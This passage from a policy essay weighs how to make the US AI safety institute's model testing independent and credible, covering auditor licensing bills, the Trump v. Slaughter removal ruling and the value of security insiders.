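In the United States, the most popular remedy is the independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Its staff would have no official duty to promote American industry. But if the companies chose and paid their own testers, money would bias the testers instead. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason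 to be generous.

Companies would have to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the tester for each job. A company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest but couldn't pick a replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would likewise accredit auditors and assign them to companies. But its fees would be opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

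Either scheme would make testing fairer between firms, but neither would settle who calls a pause, because Kalkar and colleagues want testers' findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators and courts deciding what follows. A biased official could still ignore an honest finding. They also want each finding to apply only to the system and version tested. That is scientifically careful, but it makes a finding a weak basis for stopping a whole industry.

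They concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and leave them for further research. An American tester who owned no shares in any AI company might still want America to win. The proposal also comes from people who work for evaluation organisations, which could gain business from it.

Illinois will offer a small test of the idea from 2028, when a state law will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits of catastrophic risks by auditors who are financially independent of them. The state is unusual in having some legal power over developers but little stake in AI competition, since no leading developer has its headquarters there and the state has no foreign rivals to hold back. But the law doesn't create a body that could call a pause.

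### What the bills would change

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the institute in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, double its present budget.

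The bill would help with competence and stability more than neutrality. According to Transformer, it would let the institute continue its current work with more security and a little more money. More money could lead to fewer missed warnings, because the institute can't warn about a model it hasn't tested. But a firmer legal basis may also make the institute's dual mandate harder to remove. The provision most relevant to neutrality is a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST and give it more authority.

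Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan went further in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer reported that a dispute over that provision had nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require audits of the largest developers every six months, again by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

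Both measures would put private testers between the government and the companies, which could make the evidence more reliable. But the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, would decide who could test. It could refuse a licence to an auditor that embarrassed a favoured company, or license only auditors who shared its view of China. A licensing body outside Commerce would better suit the purpose of independent testing.

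The laboratory proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would increase the conflict. It would have government funding but a private operator, like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. It could therefore pay more than a government office and recruit better scientists. It would test models for security risks, but also help promote exports, help decide which technologies needed export controls, and protect American leadership.

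Those scientists might well test models better than CAISI does, and the proposal would let them publish. But a Chinese developer would still see the same organisation finding dangers in foreign models, helping to restrict technology exports to China and helping American companies sell abroad. The laboratory would improve competence more than any of the other proposals, but it would also be the most damaging to neutrality between countries.

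### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress might want to protect the institute's director from being fired by a president who disliked a finding, but the Supreme Court made that much harder on 29 June 2026. A 1914 law let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two members because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held six to three that he had the right to.

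DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now remove at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, for instance by making or enforcing rules. The dissenting justices warned that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was among the agencies affected. So the safety regulator, which Congress separated from nuclear promotion in 1974, may now be less independent of the president than Congress intended.

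The Court left open the possibility of protecting an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to treat the Federal Reserve as an exception, partly because of the country's tradition of independent central banking. An AI institute has no such tradition.

An institute that could stop a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could fire its director for planning to stop one. The director of an institute that only tested models and published results would have a better claim to protection from removal, though the Court declined to say where executive power ends. Congress may therefore have to choose between making the institute independent and giving it the power to stop training runs.

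Congress could also put a testing office inside the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the ruling as covering "so-called independent executive agencies", so it may not apply to an office within Congress. Such an office could publish a warning, but older rulings prevent Congress from giving its own officers the power to enforce the law.

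One argument for presidential control is democratic. The US Supreme Court relied on James Madison, who in 1789 wanted a "chain of dependence" linking the lowest officials to the president, and the president to the public. A pause could cost a great deal of money and perhaps give up an important military advantage. Voters can punish a president who makes the wrong decision, but only if they learn what the testers found.

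Since *Slaughter*, a duty to publish probably protects the public more than a fixed term of office does. The ruling concerns who can fire officials, and it doesn't prevent Congress from requiring them to publish. A publication deadline that courts could enforce would bind a new director as much as the one the president had dismissed.

The Federation of American Scientists sees the decision as a reason to have private auditors do the testing, under federal supervision. The president could not then fire individual auditors. But the federal clearinghouse the Federation proposes would accredit the auditors, so a president might still control them by replacing the head of the clearinghouse.

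### The case for an insider

These remedies all assume that the main problem is a lack of trust, but an institute also has to know enough to recognise a danger. A body with a security charge has advantages there. Its staff can learn from intelligence agencies what foreign hackers can already do, and so judge whether a model adds to those abilities. In another example, from the proposal for a national AI laboratory, testers might need security clearances to judge whether a model could reveal particular secrets. A neutral scientist without a clearance might miss that danger or raise a false alarm about something spies had known for years.

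The institute also has an advantage in getting access to models. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. Because companies fear theft, they may be more willing to show an unreleased model to their own government than to an international body with Chinese members. They also have a reason to cooperate with the institute because its testers find security flaws that the companies want to fix.

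Insiders may also be able to get a finding to the people who can act on it. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In October the British AI minister told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He had no power to enforce this, but an adviser inside the government can help a minister decide when to give such a warning.

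The American institute's experience shows that a security mandate doesn't guarantee such influence. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 order, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet the institute's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An institute with little influence over its own government gives foreigners a reason to distrust it without giving the public much protection.

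The best-known neutral inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, gained access to nuclear sites through treaties, without belonging to any country's security services. But Rost points out that its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, whereas a test of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists. Even good physical evidence has often led to slow action, as in the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. An AI inspectorate would need similar consent from governments and have weaker evidence to show them.

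This is a strong case for keeping security experts involved in testing. It is a much weaker case for the competitiveness mandate than for the security mandate, because testers can study classified threats and brief a president without also having to secure American dominance of standards.
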